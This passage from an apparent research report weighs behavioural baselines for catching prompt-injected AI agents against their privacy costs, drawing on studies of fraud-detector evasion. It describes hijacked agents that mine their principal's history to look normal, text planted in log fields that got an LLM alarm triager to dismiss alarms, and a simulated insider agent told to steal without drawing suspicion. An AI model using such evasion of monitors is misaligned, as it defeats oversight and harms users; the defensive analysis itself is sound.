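| XGBoost (trees built in sequence) | 6% | 80–87% | 76–83% | 73–93% | 100% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' labels) | 10% | 54–84% | 45–78% | 64–90% | 100% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 87–89% | 85–93% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 100% | 100% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 75–94% | – | 100% |

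Even the most robust detector, the random forest, went from missing 4% of frauds to missing about 60%. BankSealer's row provides little evidence about evasion. The bank's analysts had chosen its settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious, and it already missed most of the frauds before attackers adapted.

Extra knowledge helped attackers surprisingly little unless it was complete. A bank therefore gains little by hiding its list of features from an attacker who has old payment data. But the old data came from the same bank, so even the least informed attacker was unusually well equipped, and Carminati and colleagues consider such data very hard to obtain.

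An attacker who makes several payments also has to avoid detection on all of them. The random forest caught at least one fraud against 68% to 93% of the least informed attacker's victims, and one detection could be enough to start an investigation.

An attacker with an exact copy of BankSealer avoided detection completely by dropping every payment that looked risky. Under the plan with the largest payments, this attacker took €5.3 million of a targeted €24 million from customers. The least informed attacker took €11.7 million, but the system detected the attacks on about a quarter of the victims.

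### Learning from refused payments

Infecting a customer's device is much harder than stealing a card number. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies an attacker who knows nothing about the customer's past. It cites evidence that most fraudsters don't seem to consider the cardholder's habits before their first purchase with a stolen card. The attacker is a program that learns by reinforcement, gradually favouring choices that have succeeded, and its only feedback is whether each payment goes through.

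On simulated card payments, with the customer's and shop's histories hidden, the attacker's program succeeded in 97% of its first 4,000 attempts against a neural network and 28% against a random forest. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attacker gained little from practice against it. On real payments from 2013, with hidden features chosen at random, the average success rate was 93–96% against the neural network and 64–91% against the forest.

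Each detector used one model for all customers, so the experiment didn't test a separate baseline for each person. It does show that the number of attempts matters. A refused payment can get the card blocked, and at a success rate of 28%, 4,000 attempts would mean 2,880 refusals. Someone attacking agents could experiment more easily by sending injections to thousands of inboxes and seeing which files arrive.

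### Poisoning a detector that keeps learning

A detector that keeps learning will also learn from any fraud it misses. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates an attacker who exploits this. The simulated attacker stole from 30 customers of an Italian bank over two months, starting cautiously and taking more as the detector retrained on the frauds it had accepted.

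With limited knowledge of the detector, the attacker stole between €42,000 and €388,000 in total. For 53% to 91% of the victims, the detector eventually caught a fraud, but often too late to prevent earlier losses. With full knowledge, the attacker stole up to €1.03 million and the detector caught nothing. Retraining the detector every week instead of every two weeks made little difference.

Losses to attackers with limited knowledge were at most €105,000 with two of the six detectors and at least €117,000 with the other four. Those two detectors also had the highest false-positive rates, 7% and 9%, compared with 4% to 5% for the others. Some of their resistance probably came from flagging more activity overall.

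As a defence, Paladini and colleagues also tried training the detector on artificial frauds that imitated customers' habits. In most cases this cut losses to attackers with limited knowledge by 32% to 96%, and it sometimes prevented those losses entirely. It also produced 13% to 83% more false positives.

These detectors learned from all customers together. A baseline for one principal is easier to shift because it contains much less data. With the update weight of 0.05 from the earlier email example, 14 planted emails in a row would make up half the baseline. The damage is limited to one principal, though, so the attacker has to repeat the work for each victim. Cahill and colleagues' rule of never learning from very suspicious events would not stop an attacker who shifts the baseline in small steps.

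### Choosing victims whose habits hide fraud

Some customers are much easier to steal from unnoticed than others. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) measured how much an attacker gains by finding them, based on purchases by 6,405 regular customers of an online shopping platform. The imagined attacker studied 1,921 customers' purchases, learned which habits hid fraud best, and picked the 100 most promising accounts from another group. A week of observation was enough to predict reasonably well which accounts would hide fraud.

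The table compares those accounts with randomly chosen ones, using the best of four prediction models in each case.

| Type of fraud | Undetected, random victims | Undetected, chosen victims | Average stolen, random victims | Average stolen, chosen victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random purchases | 24% | 38% | €215 | €574 |
| Amounts predicted from the victim's habits | 36% | 58% | €245 | €540 |
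| Purchases optimised for profit | 87% | 92% | €2,747 | €3,602 |

Predicting which customers a detector protects least, and targeting them, more than doubled a careless fraudster's takings. It added only 31% for a skilled fraudster, whose frauds mostly escaped detection anyway. A company can use the same predictions to choose which customers face extra checks.

An attacker who sends one injection to a thousand inboxes gets much of this benefit without studying anybody, because the resulting action needs to look normal for only a few people. If 3% of the principals regularly send files to new addresses, as recruiters or salespeople might, sending a file to the attacker's address would look normal for about 30 of them. A baseline could still prevent most of the hijacks, but it would leave the same kinds of people exposed each time.

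### Shops that sold victims' profiles

Imitation becomes a more serious threat when criminals can buy the means to do it. Genesis Market, which an international police operation shut down in April 2023, sold passwords, login cookies and browser details taken from infected computers. Buyers also got a browser that could imitate the victim's. According to the US Justice Department, the market had offered data from more than 1.5 million computers since 2018. Europol put the price of one victim's data at between 70 cents and several hundred dollars.

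Michele Campobasso and Luca Allodi described a similar Russian platform in *Impersonation-as-a-Service* (2020). The platform held profiles of more than 260,000 people, including technical and behavioural "fingerprints", and let buyers select their targets.

These profiles mainly helped a stranger imitate the victim's device and browser, which a hijacker does not need to do. They show how quickly specialisation can lower the cost of an attack. The fraudster no longer has to infect a computer or watch a victim, because someone else has already done so and sells the result for less than a dollar. Copies of agents' histories, or of the baselines themselves, would be more useful to a hijacker than these profiles.

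### Moving to another channel

Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s. According to APACS, then the payments industry's association, card fraud losses in British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses on online, phone and postal purchases rose from about £151 million to £328 million. Losses on British cards used abroad, where many shops still relied on the magnetic stripe, rose from about £93 million to £230 million.

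Online shopping was growing quickly, so thieves moving away from shops explain only part of the increase. Even so, total card losses were higher in 2008 than in 2004. Stronger authentication may have similarly shifted fraud towards authorised scams, whose share of British fraud losses has grown since 2020.

An agent gives an attacker many more channels than a payment card does. For example, a baseline of email recipients does not stop a hijacker from deleting a file. Nearly all the hijacks that DriftNet missed involved no outside address.

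Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, found a comparable gap in a simulated company of 200 people. The network had 35 kinds of log, and the detectors combined individual baselines with other signals. They still missed bulk copying of data when only one log recorded it, unless they were allowed many false alarms. Canale then added baselines for how much each account normally reads from each database table at each hour, and for how much data each copying process moves. These found 29 of the 39 missed cases with no additional false alarms. Versions that ignored the hour flagged nightly backups as theft.

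Canale wrote the new baselines after seeing which attacks had escaped, so the experiment shows that a known gap can take little effort to close. Finding the next gap is harder. The best combination of detectors found 97% of the attack types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 30% of the types added later.

### A hijacked agent can read its principal's history

A mail agent often has access to years of sent messages, contacts and attachments because it needs them for its work. A hijacked agent could use this material to make an attack look ordinary, even though the attacker has never seen it. Imitation might then be much easier than it was for BankSealer's attacker, who needed malware on each victim's computer.

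An injection that asks for more steps gives the model more chances to recognise it and refuse. Each search through old messages also leaves an entry in the trace. If the principal asked for a summary of today's mail, a search for last year's invoices is suspicious, and a request check could flag it.

Some features are much harder to imitate than others. An agent can easily copy the principal's usual hours, wording and file sizes, but stolen data has to go somewhere the attacker can read it. BankSealer's attacker had the same problem with the recipient's account. The recipient is therefore probably one of the most valuable things for a baseline to record.

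A familiar recipient isn't always safe. A criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox already controls an address the principal uses. A stranger's address can also become familiar if the agent sends it one routine reply and the baseline learns from that. A stricter baseline would count an address as familiar only if the principal had written to it personally or confirmed it. The agent would ask the principal about new contacts more often, but an attacker couldn't earn trust just by corresponding with the agent.

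Attackers with an exact copy of the detector succeeded in the 2020 bank study, which also suggests keeping the baseline, its scores and its threshold where the agent can't read them.

### How far looking normal limits the damage

Defenders of baselines can reply that an attacker who has to look normal can't take very much. Suppose an agent usually pays invoices of up to £2,000, and a hijacker wants £50,000. If the baseline flags 99% of payments that large, and somebody stops every flagged payment, the hijacker gets an average of £500 per attempt. A £2,000 payment that the baseline flags 40% of the time brings in £1,200, so the hijacker does better by adapting. The detection rate has collapsed from 99% to 40%, yet the average loss is still a small fraction of the £50,000 that the hijacker could have taken with no baseline at all. (These figures are invented.)

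The bank experiments support this argument. The mimicry attacker tested against BankSealer gave up about 99% of the possible frauds. In the 2020 study, the perfectly informed attacker stole less than half as much from BankSealer's customers as the attacker who accepted some risk of detection. A detection rate alone doesn't measure this benefit, so tests with adaptive attackers should also report how much the attackers stole.

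The limit a baseline sets is weaker if an attacker can shift it. The poisoning attacker's weekly takings grew by an average of 21% to 128% against the detectors it only partly understood. A hijacker can also stay within the limit by taking an ordinary amount from each of many principals.

Forcing an attacker to look normal may do little to limit the damage from data theft. An email with one attachment is normal for most office workers, and the attachment could be a list of every client. A baseline can force a thief to copy a database slowly, which gives a security team more time to notice, but it doesn't reduce the harm from stealing a single password. The argument that baselines limit damage is therefore strongest for payments, bulk copying and mass deletion, where doing more harm means doing something more unusual.

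### Simulated insiders and cover stories

*HBEE*, a simulation by Ferrel (2026), tested whether telling an AI agent to be careful was enough for it to avoid suspicion. A small language model played all 100 employees of an invented company. One employee had secret instructions to steal information and, in some runs, to be cautious and unremarkable. The employees exchanged messages and could name colleagues they suspected.

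The cautious insider attracted less suspicion than an innocent colleague, although Ferrel had expected it to attract more. The median number of colleagues who suspected it was zero, compared with two for a randomly chosen innocent employee. Caution hardly changed the insider's rank on a separate score based on each employee's behaviour. The average rank differed by no more than five places between the careful and careless versions.

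That could mean behavioural scores are harder to fool than colleagues. But a score that never detected the careless insider would look just as stable. The simulated employees also communicated far more evenly than real employees do, and Ferrel does not claim that the result applies to real workplaces.

Baselines alone may achieve little, even against attackers who don't adapt. In Canale's simulation, which has more realistic logs, baselines detected 7% of the attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day. Combining them with tuned rules and evidence from linked accounts and devices raised this to 71%.

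The adaptive attacker in Canale's main tests targeted a later stage, a language model that reads each alarm and decides whether analysts need to see it. The attacker could write text in a few log fields and learned only whether the model had dismissed the alarm. Excluding alarms that the model dismissed even without an attack, a small Gemini model dismissed 22% at the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. The much stronger Gemini 4 dismissed 17% at the first attempt, and three further attempts did not raise that rate. Believable business explanations worked, whereas direct orders to the model had rarely worked in a separate test.

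A fixed rule that stopped the model from dismissing high-risk alarms, or from dismissing any alarm unless it was highly confident, cut the two figures to 30% and 8%. In the complete system, the attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks, because each had raised another alarm that the attacker couldn't influence. A hijack that takes a single tool call may raise only one alarm. If a language model reviews a baseline's alarms, it is therefore safer to do as Shavit did and show it the principal's request and the agent's actions, but not the emails or web pages the agent read.

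### Detectors that have not faced an adaptive attacker

Abbasi and colleagues' audit showed that hardly any detectors of hijacked agents have been tested against attackers who have time to experiment. The detection rates that Shavit and Yu and Guo reported therefore probably overstate how often their detectors would catch such attackers.

Better tests could follow the bank studies, which varied how much attackers knew about the detector and measured how much each one stole. A test for agents would also have to let the hijacked agent read its principal's history, and let the attacker try the same injection on many principals and learn from the attempts that succeed.

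## What profiling costs in privacy

A baseline that records recipients, files and requests would probably catch more hijacks than one that records only tool names. It would also reveal more about the principal to anyone who can read it.

### What a baseline has to hold

A detector can work from much less data than the log it learns from. Cahill and colleagues' phone signatures were about a hundredth the size of the call records, and scoring a call required only the signature. Companies still have reasons to keep the log, because analysts need it to investigate alarms and developers need it to rebuild the baseline when they change its features.

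nabaos' *Anomaly Detection*, the documentation of a small software project for running agents, lists what one agent baseline stores. It keeps up to 10,000 file paths, 10,000 web domains and 10,000 tool names that the agent has used, along with message counts for each chat channel and the times of tool calls in the past week. None of this is message text, but the domains alone could show that somebody has been in touch with a cancer clinic or a divorce lawyer.

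Baselines vary widely in how much history they cover. Fawcett and Provost's phone monitors learned from 30 days of calls, while Visa's card summaries cover twelve months. An agent's baseline would need more than a year of history to recognise annual tasks such as filing a tax return.

| | Card payment | Mail agent's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Other party | A shop | Everyone the principal writes to |
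| Content | Amount and time | Text of messages and attached files |
| Purpose | Unknown | The request, in the principal's own words |
| Searches | None | Whatever the agent looked up, including health and legal questions |
| Other people's information | Little | Anything in the mail the agent reads |
| Who may have access | Card issuer, payment network and their contractors | The agent's developer, security vendors and often an employer |

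If the principal is a company, the trace may also contain its prices, customer lists and unannounced plans.

### Four purchases identify most people

Even the card record, the less detailed of the two, is hard to make anonymous. De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of card payments by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops (*Unique in the shopping mall*, 2015). The data included the shop, day and price of each purchase, but no names or account numbers. For each person, they picked a few purchases at random and checked whether anyone else in the data had made the same ones.

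Four purchases, described only by shop and day, were enough to single out 90% of the customers. Anyone who knew about a customer's four purchases from another source could then have read the rest of that customer's record. Knowing the approximate prices as well raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

Blurring purchase data gives limited protection, because an observer can make up for the lost detail by collecting more purchases. When de Montjoye and colleagues grouped shops into clusters of 350, widened each date to a 15-day window and rounded the prices, four purchases identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten identified more than 80%.

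The method assumes that the person is in the data and that the searcher already knows some of the purchases on their card record. The searcher might learn these from a shared lunch and a few social media posts. This kind of knowledge is easier to get for an agent's trace, because everyone who has exchanged email with the principal already knows several entries.

People also consider this kind of data sensitive. In a survey that de Montjoye and colleagues cite, 87% of Americans considered credit card data moderately or extremely private, compared with 68% for health and genetic information and 62% for location. A general assistant's trace could easily include all three.

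### Why a useful baseline identifies its owner

To detect a stranger, a detector compares how well recent activity fits the owner's baseline with how well it fits people in general. For a single action, one can write the evidence as

evidence = log₂(p ÷ q)

where p is the action's probability under the owner's baseline and q is its probability across everyone. The unit is again the bit, and the evidence from independent actions adds up. The owner's real activity should produce a high total, so that a stranger's low total stands out.

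Someone holding an anonymous log can run the same calculation against every baseline in a database and pick the one with the highest total. Finding one person among 1.1 million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Four purchases provide those 20 bits if each one, on average, narrows the remaining customers to one in 32. A habit that nearly everyone shares, such as sending email on weekday mornings, has almost equal values of p and q, so it does little to identify the owner but is also of little use for detecting a stranger.

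To catch a hijack, the detector only has to check whether an address is new to this principal, not whether the principal is unlike other people. The obvious way to check, though, is to keep a list of everyone the principal has written to, and hardly any two people have the same list. Shavit's baseline of tools and timing would reveal much less, but it caught only 7% of hijacked calls.

### Secondary use

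A company that collects data for security may later find a more profitable use for it. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million to settle a US government complaint about its use of phone numbers and email addresses. It had asked users to provide them for account security, then used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people had provided one or the other.

A record of someone's correspondents, searches and spending would be worth far more to an advertiser than a phone number. An agent's developer might also want to train its next model on the record, and could truthfully argue that data from real use would improve the agent.

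### Disclosure to employers and the state

Many people will use an agent that their employer provides. A baseline that can spot a hijacked agent can also show the employer when each employee starts work, how quickly they answer their manager and whether they have begun writing to a trade union.

Such information can be misused or exposed, as happened at the clothing company H&M. In 2020, Hamburg's data protection regulator fined the company €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, and had used them in decisions about people's jobs. The records came to light after a configuration error opened them to the whole company for several hours. A security baseline would gather some of the same kinds of information as a by-product, whereas H&M's managers collected it deliberately.

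Police and courts can demand the records too. In 2022, Facebook's owner Meta handed over messages between a mother and her teenage daughter about abortion pills in response to a warrant from Nebraska police. Prosecutors then used the messages against them. An agent's trace could hold similar messages, plus the searches that came before them.

Deleting data promptly gives only partial protection. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The order lasted several months.

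### Theft of the baseline

Genesis Market, described earlier, showed that criminals will pay for stolen profiles that help them imitate somebody. A stolen baseline would be harder to recover from than a stolen password, because the principal can't simply change their contacts, suppliers and working hours.

The underlying log can do harm even if nobody uses it for fraud. In 2020, a thief who had copied the patient records of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, emailed patients individually and threatened to publish the notes from their sessions unless they paid. A company that keeps full agent traces to investigate alarms may unintentionally hold similar material.

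### More false alarms for people with irregular lives

Suppose one principal's agent sends 1% of its emails to new addresses, and another's sends 20%. A rule that flags every new address produces one false alarm per 100 emails for the first principal and 20 for the second. The second principal might be a freelancer or someone who has just moved to a new country.

Scoring by surprise removes those alarms but creates a different inequality. A new address scores 6.6 bits for the first principal and 2.3 bits for the second. With a threshold of 4 bits, the second principal gets no false alarms about new addresses, but a hijacker can send that principal's files to a new address without triggering an alarm. The developer has to choose between interrupting people with varied habits and protecting them less.

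After a 24-hour learning period, the nabaos baseline raises an alert for every new domain. According to its documentation, false positives are inevitable in the first few days, especially for agents with irregular usage.

There is little evidence about who gets the false alarms, because studies of fraud detectors mostly report one rate for all customers. The Unix experiments suggest that changing habits matter, since updated baselines produced far fewer false alarms. An internal assessment by Britain's welfare department, made public in 2024, found differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality in how often a model wrongly selected people's benefit claims for investigation. The model did not compare people with their own past behaviour, so this finding is only indirect evidence about baselines. Still, a company could easily run the same check on its alarms. A low average rate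 would not show whether a few principals were getting most of them.

### What the GDPR allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. The regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples, as long as the processing is strictly necessary. A company running agents therefore has a plausible legal basis for a baseline, but it would have to justify each kind of data it collects and how long it keeps that data.

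To process "special categories" of data, which include health, religion and union membership, the company needs, in addition to a legitimate interest, a further ground such as explicit consent. This could be a serious obstacle for mail agents, because the principal can consent for themselves but not for a friend who writes to them about an illness.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. They are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Freezing someone's account might count as a significant effect, but holding back one email probably would not.

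The EU's Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. By the same reasoning, a vendor that sells anomaly scores could be responsible under Article 22 if its customers automatically lock out users with high scores.

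In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile operator had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their data to reach the result, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the person's rights.

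For a baseline, "you sent a tax file to an address you had never used" would probably provide much of such an explanation. However, an attacker can also use explanations to learn which features the detector monitors.

### Mandatory monitoring under the new payment rules

The EU's forthcoming Payment Services Regulation would require payment firms to monitor customers' behaviour as well as their transactions (Nonnemann, 2026, *New EU payment rules could expand fraud monitoring*). The think tank CEPS (2026) describes the regulation as part of a shift from checking identity to gathering intelligence about fraud, because scam victims pass identity checks.

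The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) requires the payer's bank to check each payment before carrying it out, using data on the customer's previous payments and online account access. A bank that skips the check is liable for the resulting loss. If the payer's bank can't show the customer that both banks carried out the checks, it must refund the payment.

The text also limits the data the payer's bank may use for this purpose to payment history, details of the transaction and recipient, session and device data, fraud information from other firms, and the customer's typical behaviour when using their security credentials. Banks may keep the data only as long as they need it, and never for more than five years after the customer leaves. If a customer stays for 20 years, the bank could therefore keep some of their data for up to 25 years.

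When a bank has good reason to suspect fraud, it must share data with other payment firms. This sharing excludes data on how customers typically use their credentials, but not their payment history. The text also permits payment firms to process special categories of data where necessary, with safeguards such as encryption and restricted access. These rules don't cover a company whose agent sends email, so the company has to rely on the GDPR's general rules.

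The regulation is not yet law. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a European Parliament committee approved the text on 1 December, and the full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. The rules would apply 21 months after entering into force, in autumn 2028 at the earliest.

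### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that a coded baseline might have fallen outside the law if the company holding it could not identify the people in it. Another would have rewritten Article 22. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

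The Council announced its own position in *Digital rulebook* (2026) on 21 October. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026) that the member states kept the existing definition of personal data. They also want the EU's data protection board to give an opinion on when pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) prevents outsiders from identifying people. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council draft had also dropped the rewrite of Article 22.

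Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the EU Council's position would loosen the rules on secondary use by opening personal data to AI training. That could make stored agent traces more tempting to reuse. The Council and Parliament can't start negotiating until Parliament settles its own position, so for now the existing GDPR applies unchanged.

### Keeping only metadata

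One way to reduce these risks is to record that an action happened without recording its content. Salesforce monitors its systems this way because its security team can't read customers' prompts. The best measurement of how much a detector can do with so little data comes from *Project Hertha*, a joint experiment by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England.

The project simulated a year of payments by 1.8 million accounts and hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes among them. The simulated banks had full data on their own customers. The operator of the payment system saw payments between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and codes for the sender and recipient. The table shows the share of criminal accounts that each found when it flagged 1% of accounts.

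| Detector | Known schemes | New schemes | All schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, with customer data | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system, with minimal data | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 57% | 41% | 49% |
| Payment system, without examples of past crime | 8% | 5% | 6% |

The operator did nearly as well as the banks with far less information about each person. But it could compensate by looking at the whole network, so the five-point gap doesn't show what a bank would lose by discarding its customer data. The operator was also much weaker on schemes involving few accounts. A hijack usually involves one principal and one recipient, so it resembles the cases where minimal data worked worst.

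The last row is especially concerning for baselines. Without labelled examples, the models flagged any rare pattern, and 92% to 95% of their alarms were false.

Removing content weakens detection for agents too, because the detector can no longer check what a file contains. Maxion's Unix experiments showed that even file names help. Keeping only metadata also doesn't make the records anonymous, since de Montjoye and colleagues showed that people could be re-identified from card metadata alone.

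### Hashing, and why common values are easy to guess

A hash function turns a value, such as an email address, into a fixed-length string of characters. The same address always gives the same string, and no practical method turns the string back into the address. A detector can hash each new recipient and compare the result with stored hashes, without storing any readable addresses. The nabaos baseline does this with file paths.

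A thief can recover a hashed value by hashing likely candidates and looking for a match. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a good graphics card can compute billions of hashes a second with SHA-256, the function nabaos uses. Popular web domains and standard file locations are even easier to guess, because lists of them already exist. A long, unusual file name is much safer.

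Mixing a secret key into each hash defeats this kind of guessing, unless the thief steals the key as well. How much this weakens detection depends on who shares the key. If every principal has a separate one, the company can no longer see that an address new to one employee is familiar to ten colleagues, so it loses a useful way to dismiss false alarms.

Hashing also destroys any resemblance between values. Criminals often register an address that differs by one letter from a real supplier's. A detector that stores only a hash of the supplier's address can detect that the new address is unfamiliar, but not that it imitates the real one.

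### Deleting history sooner

Short retention limits what a thief, an employer or a court can obtain, but it also removes occasional contacts from the baseline. If a principal writes to a solicitor at random times, once every 90 days on average, the chance that the baseline has no record of the solicitor when the next email goes out is e^(−T/90), where T is the retention period in days.

| History kept | Chance that the solicitor looks new |
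|---|---|
| 30 days | 72% |
| 90 days | 37% |
| 365 days | 2% |

A company can reduce this trade-off by deleting the full trace after a few weeks and keeping only a list of hashed contacts for longer. Analysts would then have less evidence when they investigate an old incident.

### Baselines on the device and federated learning

Keeping the baseline on the principal's own phone or computer deals with several of the harms, because no company holds a large store of profiles to sell, leak or hand over. But an employer can still inspect a work laptop, and malware could copy the baseline. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the device also has to be online to approve each action.

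Confining a detector to one device weakens detection mainly because the detector can't compare its user with other people. BankSealer, by contrast, relied on similar customers' histories when someone had made few payments. The developer also can't easily find out which hijacks the detector missed.

Federated learning restores some of this. Each device trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model's settings, which a server averages across many devices. In 2025, the bank messaging network Swift reported that, in an experiment using artificial transactions, a model trained this way with 13 banks was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. This comparison measures the benefit of learning from several banks, but gives little evidence of how much detection the banks gave up by not pooling their records.

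Researchers at MIT showed in 2019 that an observer can sometimes reconstruct the training images or text from the updates themselves. Encrypting the updates so that the server can read only their total makes this harder, but also makes it harder to notice a participant who sends poisoned updates.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result reveals little about whether any one record was in the data. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε.

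For an individual baseline, this guarantee conflicts directly with the detector's job. Suppose it protects each email in the principal's history. An address that the principal has never used and one they have used once differ by a single record, so

P(alarm for an unused address) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm for an address used once)

With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7. A detector that flags 90% of emails to unused addresses must then flag at least 33% of emails to addresses the principal has used once, and at least 12% of those to addresses used twice. Only emails to addresses with a longer history can avoid these false alarms. A larger ε reduces the false alarms but makes it easier to work out whom the principal has written to.

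The same noise does almost no damage to a pooled record. If 3,000 of a company's 100,000 principals have written to an address, an error of one or two in the count doesn't matter. Differential privacy therefore suits the pooled records that help new principals much better than it suits a record of one person's habits.
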